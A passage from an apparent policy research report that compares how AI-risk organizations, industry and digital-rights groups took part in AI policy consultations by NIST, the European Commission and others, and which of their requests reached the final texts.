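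Australia asked for comments on an AI ethics framework in 2019, and UNESCO on a draft recommendation in 2020. It is unclear whether AI-risk organizations answered either call.

| Call | Responses | AI-risk organizations known to have answered | Minimum strict share | Known additions to the broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 (baseline) | 161 | MIRI (twice), FHI, FLI | 2.5% | OpenAI |
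| House of Lords, 2017 | About 200 | CSER, FHI | 1.0% | Unknown |
| US research plan, 2018 | 46 | None | 0% | OpenAI |
| US export controls, 2018–19 | Nearly 250 | CSER | 0.4% | CSET |
| EU draft ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | More than 500 | CSER | Under 0.2% | Unknown |
| UN digital panel, 2018–19 | Unknown | CSER | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian ethics framework, 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
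| OMB draft guidance, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UNESCO draft recommendation, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The zero for the US research plan is reliable because NITRD published the full list of respondents. The other shares could rise if more respondents were identified. CSER, one of the more active organizations, appears in four rows but did not respond to NIST, so a count based only on NIST's lists would have placed it among the least active.

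### Seats instead of comments

Involvement in the OECD principles of May 2019 has to be measured differently. The OECD appointed a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who worked out the principles in a few meetings over the winter of 2018–19. Organizations outside the group had no draft to comment on, so neither a participation rate nor a share of respondents can be calculated.

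It is possible to count seats:

*Seat share = seats held by people from a group ÷ all seats*

A seat share reflects the appointing body's choices more than an organization's willingness to take part. It also should not be added to a count of comments, because a member sees each draft and can object before the text is settled, while a commenter writes once with no assurance that anyone will read it.

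The European Commission appointed 52 members to its expert group in 2018. One was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded both CSER and FLI. The membership list gave his affiliation as Ambient Sound Investments, an investment company, so he does not count as a representative of an AI-risk organization if members are classified by listed affiliation. If their other ties are counted, the AI-risk field had at least one of the 52 seats, or 1.9 percent.

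This report counts comments under the name of the body that sent them. Applying the same rule to seats would exclude Tallinn, which seems wrong, because a member's knowledge and concerns matter most in a meeting, and Tallinn had been funding work on AI risk for years. The drafters of the European guidelines heard from the field both through him, as a founder of CSER who sat in the group, and through CSER's comments on the draft.

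The number of seats AI-risk organizations had in the OECD's expert group is unknown. Even a confirmed zero would be weak evidence that the OECD had overlooked them. If it had drawn 50 members at random from a pool in which 2 percent of people came from AI-risk organizations, roughly their share of the comments to NIST in 2019, they would have had one seat on average, but the chance of their having none would have been 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Three or more seats would be more informative, since that would happen by chance only about 8 percent of the time. The OECD did not choose at random, but in a group of this size a single appointment could still be the difference between no seats and a proportional share.

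Other bodies invited people from AI-risk organizations to speak or to lead discussions. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence put its first eight questions to Bostrom and the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, according to the contents page of its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The Entrepreneurs Network reported that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" in that session and left them to FHI's written evidence.

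The UN gave FLI a longer-lasting role. In 2020, the Secretary-General followed up the digital panel's report with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and FLI became a "co-champion" of its recommendation on AI. According to FLI's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022), it held its own consultation that September on AI and "the Promotion of Peace", a subject closer to disarmament than to alignment. Participants called for a wider range of voices, more involvement from companies, and steps beyond guiding principles.

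## Comparison with industry and other civil-society groups

AI-risk organizations sent about 2 percent of the comments on NIST's first call in 2019. Whether they commented unusually rarely depends on how often other organizations did. They can be compared with the companies and trade associations that would have to follow the rules, and with digital-rights groups, which, like AI-risk organizations, had no products at stake.

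### Sixteen organizations and six consultations

For industry, the table below covers Google, Microsoft, IBM and two trade associations: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and BSA, which represents software makers. It also covers four digital-rights groups: EPIC and CDT in Washington; the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI; and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of civil-liberties organizations.

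"No" means the organization does not appear on a complete list of respondents. "Staff" means some of its researchers responded but did not sign on its behalf. A question mark means it is unconfirmed whether the organization responded.

| Organization | House of Lords 2017 | US research plan 2018 | NIST request 2019 | NIST draft 2019 | OMB 2020 | White Paper 2020 | Rate on the three complete lists |
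|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes (FHI) | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| FLI | ? | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| CSER | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Staff | 0 of 3 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Yes | No | Staff | Staff | ? | Staff | 0 or 2 of 3 |
| CHAI | ? | No | Yes | No | ? | ? | 1 of 3 |
| MIRI | ? | No | No | No | ? | ? | 0 of 3 |
| OpenAI | ? | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | 2 of 3 |
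| EPIC | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? | 2 of 3 |
| CDT | ? | No | Yes | No | ? | ? | 1 of 3 |
| EDRi | ? | No | No | No | ? | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| AI Now | ? | No | No | No | ? | ? | 0 of 3 |
| Google | ? | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | 3 of 3 |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | 3 of 3 |
| ITI | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | 3 of 3 |
| BSA | ? | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | 2 of 3 |

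The first column relies partly on the House of Lords' *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. This notice names Microsoft, IBM, FHI and the Leverhulme Centre only as examples of the bodies whose evidence the committee accepted, so an organization it doesn't name may still have submitted evidence. The EU's draft ethics guidelines have no column because the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) gives the number of comments but not who sent them. Of the sixteen organizations, only CSER is known to have commented on the draft.

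The rows for CSER and the Leverhulme Centre are hard to separate. CSER named Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield as its own people when they contributed to written evidence for the Lords in 2017, but NIST listed them under the Leverhulme Centre two years later. Crediting the NIST filings to CSER would raise its rate from 0 of 3 to 2 of 3 and leave the Leverhulme Centre with none. Crediting the filings to both centers would count the same two people twice.

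### Participation rates

Response rates can be calculated only for the US research plan and the two NIST calls, because only these have complete lists of respondents. All six AI-risk organizations (GovAI, FLI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre, CHAI and MIRI) existed by September 2018, when the first of the three calls opened, so together they had 18 chances to respond. GovAI and FLI each responded to two calls, CHAI responded to one, and the other three responded to none under their own names, for a total of 5 responses out of 18.

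*Participation rate = (2 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 18 = 5 ÷ 18 = 27.8%*

The same method gives these results for the other groups:

| Group | Answers | Chances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (five organizations) | 12 | 15 | 80.0% |
| AI-risk organizations (six) | 5 | 18 | 27.8% |
| The same, with the two researchers' filings credited to one Cambridge center | 7 | 18 | 38.9% |
| Digital-rights groups (four) | 3 | 12 | 25.0% |
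| The same, without EDRi | 3 | 9 | 33.3% |

AI-risk organizations responded to consultations about as often as digital-rights groups did. Their slight lead is not meaningful, since one more letter from CDT would have put the digital-rights groups ahead. OpenAI responded to two of three consultations, as many as EPIC and BSA and more than Google.

Much of the AI-risk organizations' low response rate is due to the call on the research plan, which none of them answered. Their rate was 42 percent for the two NIST calls alone and falls to 28 percent when the research plan is included. The digital-rights groups' rate is 25 percent either way, because EPIC commented on the research plan.

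All three complete lists are also American, which puts European organizations at a disadvantage. EDRi could have written to NIST, so its three absences count like any other group's, but a Brussels network had little reason to comment on how US agencies should take part in standards work. EDRi did respond when the European Commission consulted on a law for Europe. CSER's zero is also misleading, because CSER responded to several other consultations.

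### Shares and rates

Because the groups differ so much in size, the share of each that responded gives a different picture from the number of responses. With repeat filings merged, NIST's first call drew 51 industry respondents and two AI-risk submissions. If 5,000 American companies and associations had a stake in AI standards, which is probably too low an estimate, about 1 percent of them responded. Three of the six AI-risk organizations, or 50 percent, wrote or signed a letter.

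For industry to match that rate, 2,500 companies and associations would have had to respond. The two AI-risk submissions would then have made up less than 0.1 percent of the list, even though the AI-risk organizations had done nothing differently.

The response rate measures how willing each group was to write, but each group's share of the letters still matters to a drafter because it measures what reached NIST. The drafter has to read all 51 industry letters, whatever proportion of industry sent them.

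Response rates also have a weakness, because they depend on which organizations are included in the group. The five industry organizations in the table are among the best known in technology policy, and a random sample of companies would have a rate close to zero. The 80 percent figure therefore describes large firms and associations that follow federal policy closely. That is a demanding standard for a research center with a staff of five, though arguably the right one for judging who was in a position to influence the text.

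Only eight organizations appear on all three lists of respondents from NITRD and NIST: Accenture, IBM, Microsoft, the software company Workday, ITI, the Software & Information Industry Association, and the nonprofit research organizations MITRE and CNA. Six of the eight are from industry, and none is an AI-risk organization or digital-rights group. IEEE would be a ninth if its American branch and its parent counted as one.

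### What business and other groups told the Commission

In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) compared the preferences that businesses and other organizations expressed in the consultation on the Commission's White Paper. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505.

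Excluding respondents who could not be identified probably removed many organizations as well as citizens. A Commission official counted 809 survey responses from respondents other than citizens. The 505 respondents in the sample and the 119 from outside the EU add up to 624. If both counts classified respondents in the same way, the exclusion removed about 185 organizations, or 23 percent of the 809.

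The researchers did not have to code any text, because they used the survey's tick-box answers. They built two scores for each respondent, both running from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"):

- *Concern* is the average of a respondent's ratings for the survey's six concerns about AI.
- *Stringency* is the average of six answers about possible legal requirements. These covered training data, record-keeping, information on a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

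They then used a regression model to estimate the average score for each type of respondent:

| Respondents | Number in sample | Concern | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business scored between 0.47 and 0.68 points lower than the other groups on concern, and between 0.36 and 0.58 points lower on stringency. The differences on concern are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are differences in degree of support. The business average of 3.92 is close to the score for ticking "important" for all six concerns. Ticking "very important" for four and "important" for two would give 4.67, a little above the NGO average.

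The survey may understate the disagreement, because many NGOs gave ratings near the top of the scale. A respondent who wanted human oversight and one who wanted to outlaw the system could both give human oversight a 5.

Technology companies were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, though the evidence for this difference is weak. They wanted almost as much regulation (4.06 against 4.22), and the gap could easily be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may have wanted predictable rules.

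The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The predicted concern score for businesses was about 4.1 in countries with the weakest sectors and 3.8 in those with the strongest, and the predicted stringency score was 4.4 and 4.1, respectively.

### Where the AI-risk submissions fit

Most of the AI-risk submissions probably fall outside this sample, since OpenAI and FLI are American. The sample does include foreign organizations that reported an office in the EU, such as the Japanese company Fujitsu, which gave a Belgian location, so FLI would be included only if it had also reported an EU office.

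GovAI was in Oxford, and the United Kingdom had left the EU less than three weeks before the consultation opened. The article does not explain how British respondents were classified, but "located within the EU" would ordinarily exclude them. The Cambridge group is harder to classify because its six members also worked in Valencia and Copenhagen and could have given a Spanish or Danish address.

Including all the AI-risk submissions would hardly have changed the results. If the sample's 304 respondents from outside business averaged 4.5 on concern, adding three AI-risk submissions with the maximum score of 5 would raise the average by about 0.005. When Tallberg and colleagues put the 119 non-EU responses back in as a check, the results were very similar, and the gap between business and other respondents also appeared among the non-EU responses.

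The study therefore can't show what AI-risk organizations wanted, but its concern scale can be used to compare them with other groups. The Cambridge group's answers score 5.00, the maximum and higher than any group's average in the table, so on this survey, at least, it resembled a concerned NGO.

### What industry asked for

The AI-risk organizations had more in common with industry when they wrote to NIST. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, organized its letter around three principles: work with the private sector, recognize that AI differs from one industry to another, and take part in international standards bodies. It presented all three as ways to keep the United States ahead in AI.

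Under these principles, it made seven specific recommendations. It wanted NIST to:

- help companies and researchers get access to large federal datasets
- bring people together to discuss explainability and accountability
- set research priorities that complement private investment
- develop flexible definitions of the characteristics of trustworthy AI
- support companies' efforts to measure performance in particular settings
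- promote American participation in international bodies
- guide agencies on using international standards in their purchasing

Under the scheme used for the AI-risk letters, five of these requests concern process, two concern other technical properties, and none concerns a system's goals. Process makes up 71 percent of the list, compared with 62.5 percent for CHAI, OpenAI and the joint group together. Several requests are also nearly the same as those of the joint group, which had asked for American involvement in international bodies and for standards in government purchasing. Both the joint group and Business Roundtable warned against overly prescriptive rules.

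Business Roundtable and the joint group disagreed about when the government should set standards. Business Roundtable wanted it to avoid "premature standards setting" for uses of AI that were still new. The joint group had argued that companies gain little from safety standards for early research, so the government should not wait for companies to ask for them. The two positions were compatible on international cooperation, but a drafter would have to choose between them on whether to write a safety standard before there was a market for it.

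Google (2019) gave more attention to bias. It told NIST that a machine learning model may learn, or even amplify, prejudices in its training data. For example, a job-matching system might come to favor men for chief executive interviews. EPIC and CDT could have used the same example. Industry and the digital-rights groups shared a concern about fairness, but they disagreed more over what the government should do about it.

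Some industry comments on NIST's July draft were very narrow. Microsoft (2019) pointed out that one item in a list of tools was not really a tool, and suggested either changing the heading or shortening the list. BSA (2019), IBM and the joint group also commented on the draft. Some of the joint group's ten edits would have suited a digital-rights group.

One proposed edit would have deleted a sentence saying that it was ultimately up to a system's owners to decide which risks to accept. The joint group objected that the sentence ignored the effects on everyone else. It also asked NIST to make auditing tools cover "the broader consequences of using the AI system", such as disproportionate effects on particular communities.

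The group also proposed adding "fairness and accountability" to the draft's list of trustworthy characteristics, which already contained accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy. It did not propose alignment, although this list was the most obvious place to do so, since NIST asked for exact wording in its template and the addition would have taken a few words. None of the group's ten edits dealt with a system's objectives.

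In Europe, industry mostly wanted the Commission to require less of companies. The French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation put more emphasis on "concerns than on opportunities". The technology association CCIA Europe warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". According to Tallberg and colleagues, business generally favored more self-regulation.

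On these points, the AI-risk organizations were on the other side, since FLI wanted stricter liability and the Cambridge group opposed self-assessment.

### What digital-rights groups asked for

The digital-rights groups shared that distrust of self-regulation but went further. In EDRi's *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020), a summary of its answer to the White Paper, the network called for bans on five kinds of use:

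- indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places
- decisions about essential public services, such as social security, that AI alone makes
- systems that claim to identify emotions, behavior or sensitive traits such as race or disability in the delivery of essential services
- predictive policing
- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that identify targets for lethal force

EDRi also wanted every AI system to undergo a human rights impact assessment, whether or not the law classed it as high-risk. It asked for mandatory democratic oversight when governments buy or use AI, and for authorities to consult the marginalized groups it is most likely to harm. EPIC had made similar requests to OMB a few months earlier, including a ban on "unitary scoring" (giving a person a single score for many purposes).

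Researchers at the Welsh institute WISERD found related themes when they analyzed 400 position papers on the White Paper. *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU* reports that respondents saw civil society as a watchdog that should protect human rights, promote equality and help build trust. Alignment was not among the themes, but WISERD was studying the role of civil society, so this does not show that the papers ignored alignment.

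EDRi and the AI-risk organizations agreed on several points. They thought the Commission should consider harm to society as well as to individuals. GovAI objected that a list of high-risk sectors would miss systems used across many sectors, and EDRi opposed exemptions based on sector. FLI and the Cambridge group supported a five-level risk scheme that would ban uses at the highest level, so they accepted that some uses might have to be illegal.

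GovAI and EDRi disagreed about how evenly the rules should apply. GovAI wanted risk assessments to take account of the number of users, partly because this would spare many small companies the burden. EDRi opposed exemptions based on company size and wanted the same assessment for all systems. A small firm that sells a predictive policing tool to one town would have a light burden under GovAI's approach, unless the severity of the harm outweighed the small number of users, whereas EDRi would ban the tool.

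They also had different reasons for doubting that human oversight would be enough. The Cambridge group worried that operators would come to trust the system and stop checking it. EDRi thought that oversight was crucial but that no amount of it could repair the damage from some uses. It wanted the EU to "move beyond technical fixes".

Better alignment would not answer that objection. Suppose a police force uses a system to predict where officers will make the most arrests, and the system does exactly what the police want. The police may still send officers repeatedly to neighborhoods they already police heavily. EDRi would object to the police force's decision to use such a system at all.

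### Whether anyone else raised a system's goals

When the digital-rights groups asked about purposes, they meant the purposes of the people using AI. EDRi criticized the Commission for promoting AI in the public sector without requiring evidence to "justify the need or the purpose". PICUM, a Brussels organization that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, raised the same problem in its response. The Commission used the word in a similar way in its survey question on whether the law should require information on a system's purpose.

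A system's stated purpose and the objective it pursues can differ. The hospital in the waiting-list example could truthfully declare that its system was meant to get patients treated sooner, while the system worked to reduce the number of names on the list. A rule that required only the declaration would not reveal the difference.

Google's hiring example is closer to an alignment problem. A company that uses a job-matching system wants good chief executives, but a system trained on past decisions learns to imitate those decisions. In that sense it pursues the wrong goal, and the better it works, the more closely it reproduces past decisions. Google presented this as a problem with the data, so the natural remedy was better data. CHAI would probably have questioned the objective as well.

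Business Roundtable's letter, EDRi's summary and EPIC's recommendations to OMB contain no request about what a system optimizes for. But these are a few texts among hundreds, and outsiders had raised the subject before. In 2016, GoodAI, X and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) raised it in their responses to the White House. Those were three of the 156 responses from outside the broad count, or 1.9 percent.

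At the 2016 rate, one or two of the 92 other comments on NIST's first call would have mentioned a system's goals, and the chance that none did would be about 17 percent. The rate was probably lower in 2019, because NIST asked about standards, while the White House had specifically asked about safety and control. Two of the three organizations that raised the subject in 2016, GoodAI and AAAI, are also missing from both of NIST's lists. The third, X, is not listed under its own name, although Google is.

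## Did the requests reach the final texts?

Industry, digital-rights groups and AI-risk organizations often asked for similar things, so a passage that matches one group's request may have come from another group, or from the drafters themselves. A fair test of influence takes four steps, in this order:

1. Take a specific request, preferably one with exact wording.
2. Compare the draft and the final text at the place where the change would go.
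3. Find out who else asked for the same thing, and whether the wording has an older source.
4. Only then consider whether the request influenced the drafters.

The second step avoids crediting a commenter with text that was already there. The third matters most for popular requests, which have many possible sources. Some doubt remains even after all four steps, because NIST also discussed its plan with White House officials and other agencies, and its list of comments does not include those conversations.

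### The joint group's ten edits

The filing that the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) and its partners sent NIST on 19 July is easy to check against the final plan, because it gave a line number for each of its ten edits and exact wording for almost all of them. NIST published a draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) on 2 July and submitted the final plan on 9 August. The plan's wording mattered for some time afterward, since NIST (2022) was still reporting to Congress on its recommendations more than two and a half years later.

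| Edit | What the group asked for | What NIST published in August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appendix matching standards to each row of two tables | No such appendix, but new examples in footnotes to three rows | Arguable |
| 2 | Delete the sentence leaving risk decisions to system owners | The sentence, with "and users" and "within existing regulations and policies" added | Partly adopted |
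| 3 | Add a sentence saying that work on ethical standards was under way | No such sentence | Not adopted |
| 4 | Replace a sentence that tied ethics in standards to the degree of risk | The same sentence in more detail | Not adopted |
| 5 | Add a bullet on safety throughout the life cycle | The bullet, word for word | Adopted |
| 6 | Add "fairness and accountability" to the trustworthy list | Accountability, but not fairness | Partly adopted |
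| 7 | Add "security" to the uses of testing | The added word | Adopted |
| 8 | Have auditing tools cover the "broader consequences" of using a system | New text on outcomes, risks and impacts | Arguable |
| 9 | Add "safe and trustworthy" to the products agencies buy | No change of that kind | Not adopted |
| 10 | Ask agencies to be "principled, but flexible" about standards | "Be flexible" | Not adopted |

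NIST adopted two of the ten edits in full and two in part, and left out four. The other two, edits 1 and 8, could be counted as adopted or left out. The group had labeled the first five edits "major" and the last five "minor", and NIST adopted one in full and one in part from each set. Since none of the ten mentions a system's goals, NIST could have accepted them all without adding anything about alignment.

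Edit 6, a minor one, concerned the draft's list of trustworthy characteristics. In the final list, NIST replaced robustness with resiliency, dropped privacy, and added objectivity and accountability. Objectivity may have been its answer to the request for fairness, but a rule can be objective without being fair. For example, a lender can apply the same rule to every applicant and still exclude most people from one neighborhood. Accountability was a limited addition, because NIST included it in only one of the four places where it listed the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

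The group objected to the sentence in edit 2 because system owners have to obey existing rules and because their decisions affect other people. NIST dealt with the first objection by adding the legal limits. It also specified that the "risk" in the preceding passage was risk to "individuals, communities, and society at large". But the final sentence still lets owners and users decide which risks to accept, including risks that fall on others, so a hospital could accept a risk on behalf of its patients.

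On edit 4, NIST moved further from the group's position. The group had worried that readers would think low-risk systems needed little or no attention to ethics, but NIST tied ethical considerations to the "type, likelihood, degree, and consequence" of risk. A year later, GovAI itself asked the European Commission to separate likelihood from severity, although for a different purpose.

For edit 8, NIST rewrote the passage to say that auditing tools could help document gaps between a system's predicted and achieved outcomes. An audit for such gaps would miss the problem with the hospital system that sends confusing letters, because its managers predicted a shorter waiting list and got one.

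### Who else asked for the same changes

Edit 5 is the most likely to have influenced NIST, which probably copied the sentence from the group's filing. NIST's bullet matches the group's 18 words exactly, and NIST changed "two areas" of consensus to three to include it. However, the group said that it was repeating one of the OECD principles, which the US government had already endorsed, and that other respondents had made the same point. The OECD's summary of its principles also says that AI should "function in a robust, secure and safe way". Only the opening words, "Standards should facilitate AI systems that", seem to be the group's own.

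The evidence that edit 2 influenced the final text is weaker. DHS (2019) also asked NIST to delete the sentence about system owners, and proposed replacing it with a duty to comply with the law. GSA called the passage "an important caveat" because officials who want to be safe tend to choose the strictest approach. NIST kept the sentence and added a legal limit, which is closer to DHS's proposal than to the joint group's simple deletion. NIST could have arrived at the same wording without the joint group's comments.

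The other partial successes also had several possible sources. GSA complained that the draft mentioned fairness only once. Business Roundtable had asked NIST in June to bring people together to discuss accountability, which is also an OECD principle. On auditing tools, DHS, GSA and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (2019) all commented on the same passage as the joint group. Edit 7 consists of one common word, so the match is weak evidence of who suggested it. Someone might also have suggested it in one of the 42 other filings NIST received.

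### How other filings fared

GSA's filing gives a rough benchmark. Of its 21 numbered comments, 20 are requests and one is praise. Six of the requests have a clear match in the final plan, and two more have a partial one. One GSA employee asked for definitions that would "facilitate uniformity across the board in vocabulary and nomenclature", and NIST used those words. Another pointed out that "multi-channel" was unclear, and NIST changed it to "multi-path".

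| Filing | Requests | Clearly adopted | Adopted at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint group | 10 | 2 (20%) | 4 to 6 (40–60%) |
| GSA | 20 | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) |
| CSET | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The joint group did about as well as GSA, a federal agency commenting on a plan for federal agencies. One more adopted edit would have given the group the same rate of clear successes. GSA's matches need the same caution. GSA asked NIST to list an IEEE standard on machines that imitate empathy, and NIST did, but IEEE also commented on the draft and had an obvious interest in having all its standards listed, so GSA's request may not be why NIST added it.

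CSET (2019) sent a letter with five broad suggestions instead of line edits. It asked NIST to say more about foundational research, propose a National AI Testbed, name the international bodies that agencies should prioritize, concentrate on areas that industry neglects, and discuss performance standards in the section on timing. None has a clear match in the final plan, including the testbed, which the joint group and OpenAI had also requested in June. On international bodies, NIST added a sentence that reads like a refusal: "This plan intentionally does not single out any individual SDO" (a standards development organization).

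Timing probably explains part of why small changes with ready-made wording did better than new programs once the plan was in draft. NIST had to deliver the plan by 10 August, three weeks after comments closed. Its staff could add a bullet in that time, but a national testbed would have needed money and the agreement of other agencies. *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, a LessWrong post from that July, urged readers to send safety comments, but its author did not know what kind would have the most influence.

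### Looking for CHAI's argument

CHAI wrote in June, before there was a draft, so its letter could have influenced either the draft or the final plan. Neither mentions assistance games, uncertainty about objectives or the danger of optimizing an incomplete goal. NIST did not adopt CHAI's proposals for an outside audit, long-term studies of users or published accounts of side effects. The plan does support research on trustworthy AI and work on international standards, which CHAI wanted, but many others wanted these too.

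The nearest passage is a footnote that NIST added to the final version. In it, NIST advises organizations to "consider and articulate the values" that their product should contain, and then build systems that incorporate them. The developer decides in advance what the machine should value, so this is close to the approach that CHAI had criticized, even though it sounds like alignment.

In another new footnote, NIST wrote that some parts of AI "do not lend themselves to standardization", such as its mathematical foundations, including learning theory and optimization. CHAI's proposal began with these foundations. NIST may not have had CHAI in mind, but a drafter who accepted the footnote would have had a reason to treat assistance games as a subject for researchers rather than for standards.

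NIST had come slightly closer to addressing a system's purpose in the draft, which called for a clear statement of "intent of design" so that users could decide whether an AI system suited a new application. GSA objected, correctly, that the surrounding list was about standards, not AI systems. In the final version, NIST asked for a clear statement of what each standard is for, which removed the passage about what designers meant a system to do. NIST did add a line elsewhere about retesting systems that people reuse outside their "original intent", but that covers systems given a new task, while CHAI was worried about systems with the wrong objective for the task they already had.

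### Four requests to the European Commission

The comparison is harder in Europe because the AI-risk organizations were commenting on a White Paper rather than a draft bill. The Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Parliament and the member states rewrote much of it in between, so a match with the final Act is weaker evidence of the organizations' influence than a match with the proposal.

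| Request | Proposal of April 2021 | Act of 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge risk by probability and severity | Both count when the Commission adds uses to the high-risk list | Also the legal definition of "risk" | Adopted |
| Have more than two levels of risk | Banned uses, high-risk uses, uses with transparency duties, and everything else | The same levels, plus separate rules for general-purpose models | Adopted in substance |
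| Reassess systems that keep learning | New assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes planned in advance | The same rule | Partly adopted |
| Set up a shared database of incidents | Duty to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days | The same duty, with shorter deadlines for the gravest cases | Partly adopted |

All four requests reached the final texts in some form, but none of the ideas was new. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the federal government, had already recommended in October 2019 that regulators consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm. It also proposed the five-level scheme that FLI, the Cambridge group and at least six position papers endorsed. The Act's definition of risk is almost identical to the one in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The European Commission's proposal did not define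 risk, and the legislators who later added the definition could have taken it from the 2017 regulation without reading GovAI's submission.

The same regulation is a likely model for the AI Act's rules on incident reporting. It gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days to report a death, and two days to report a serious public health threat. The Act has the same three deadlines, although its two-day rule covers different emergencies, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. GovAI had wanted a shared database, but under the Act, reports go to the authorities, so a developer may never learn about a competitor's accident.

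The Commission had already written in the White Paper that systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments. FLI added a request for reassessment at set intervals. The Act instead requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes in a way that its provider did not plan and that affects its compliance or intended purpose. A US proposal took a similar approach to planned changes. NIST quoted from it in the final plan, noting that the Food and Drug Administration was considering rules that would let medical software change as it learned.

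Suppose FLI's cleaning robot counted as high-risk and learned to wedge fire doors open. If the developer had planned only for it to learn new routes, the new behavior would probably require reassessment, but somebody would have to notice it first. An inspection every six months might find the problem even if nobody had reported it. The Act comes closer to FLI's request when an independent body has certified the system, because the certificate expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

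Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, do not need that certificate, because providers can assess their own systems. The Cambridge group's main request was for independent testing before sale, so it was met less fully than the four requests in the table.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. It proposed no change to the definition of risk or the rule on systems that keep learning.

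### Lake's test of 326 position papers

In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) looked for a general pattern in what reached the Act. Lake started with 440 position papers on the White Paper and removed 114 that were too short or not in English. A program then searched each sentence of the remaining 326 for words linked to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or certification. Explicit demands counted for more than descriptions.

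This gave each paper a profile showing how much weight it put on each theme. Lake sorted the profiles into six clusters, called "coalitions", although their members had not necessarily worked together. The largest emphasized technical governance. The others emphasized rights, innovation, the practical concerns of industry, medical safety, or a mixture. Lake made similar profiles of the White Paper and the 2024 Act, then measured how close each coalition was to both:

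*Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

Here a and b are two profiles, each a list of theme weights. The result is 1 if both have the same mix of themes and 0 if they have none in common. In an invented example with two themes, the White Paper gives equal weight to governance and innovation, while the Act gives 80 percent to governance and 20 percent to innovation.

| Coalition | Governance / innovation | Similarity to White Paper | Similarity to Act | Change |
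|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly governance | 70 / 30 | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.06 |
| Mostly innovation | 30 / 70 | 0.93 | 0.61 | −0.32 |

According to Lake, similarity fell for all six real coalitions. It fell least for technical governance and most for the innovation and industry coalitions, with rights in between. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering": a law has to specify who must do what and who will check, so requests already written that way survive better than broad values or strategies. Rights-based demands survived when they became bans or rules on human oversight. The result for industry suggests that more money and staff were not enough to carry requests into the final texts.

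The explanation is plausible, but the measurements support it only weakly. The word "regulation" counted towards the governance theme, and the Act refers to itself throughout as "this Regulation". Unless Lake removed those references when cleaning the text, the Act would score highly on governance whatever it required. The program also counted a mention of the Catalan Competition Authority as a statement about competitiveness. Lake writes that about 9 percent of sentences expressed a belief, but according to an appendix, 51 percent of the sentences in the typical paper matched no rule, which implies that about half did match. Negative values mean closer agreement with the Act in the main chart's caption, but less agreement in the text.

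The language filter may also have made mistakes. One excluded file is labeled "German" but has a name beginning "PAI_response". PAI is the usual abbreviation for the Partnership on AI, an American organization that writes in English. If the file is its submission, at least five organizations in the broad count answered the White Paper instead of four, and those five make up 0.4 percent of the 1,215 survey responses.

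Lake acknowledges that the study cannot establish causes, because it compares texts and does not examine how officials made decisions. The study also cannot show that rewriting a request would have gotten it into the final text. Organizations that wrote about certification and oversight may have done better because the Commission already wanted both.

### Alignment requests as legal duties

None of the themes Lake names concerns a system's goals, so the thesis has no direct evidence about alignment. If its explanation is right, though, most of what CHAI told NIST was in a form drafters would find hard to use. A company could not work out what to do, or an inspector what to check, from "Machines should be uncertain about human preferences." CHAI's proposed audit came closer to a usable requirement, but the auditors would still have needed an agreed way to measure benefit and harm.

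The Act's two passages about goals fit Lake's pattern. The introductory recitals, which explain a law but do not create duties, list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. The binding part has a narrower requirement that providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models record in their technical documentation what the system or model "is designed to optimise for".

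The second passage was already in the 2021 proposal and probably came from the White Paper's footnote on record-keeping. None of the three AI-risk submissions had addressed that footnote, so this duty concerning a system's objective seems to have come from the Commission's own staff. The duty is easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether the entry is there.

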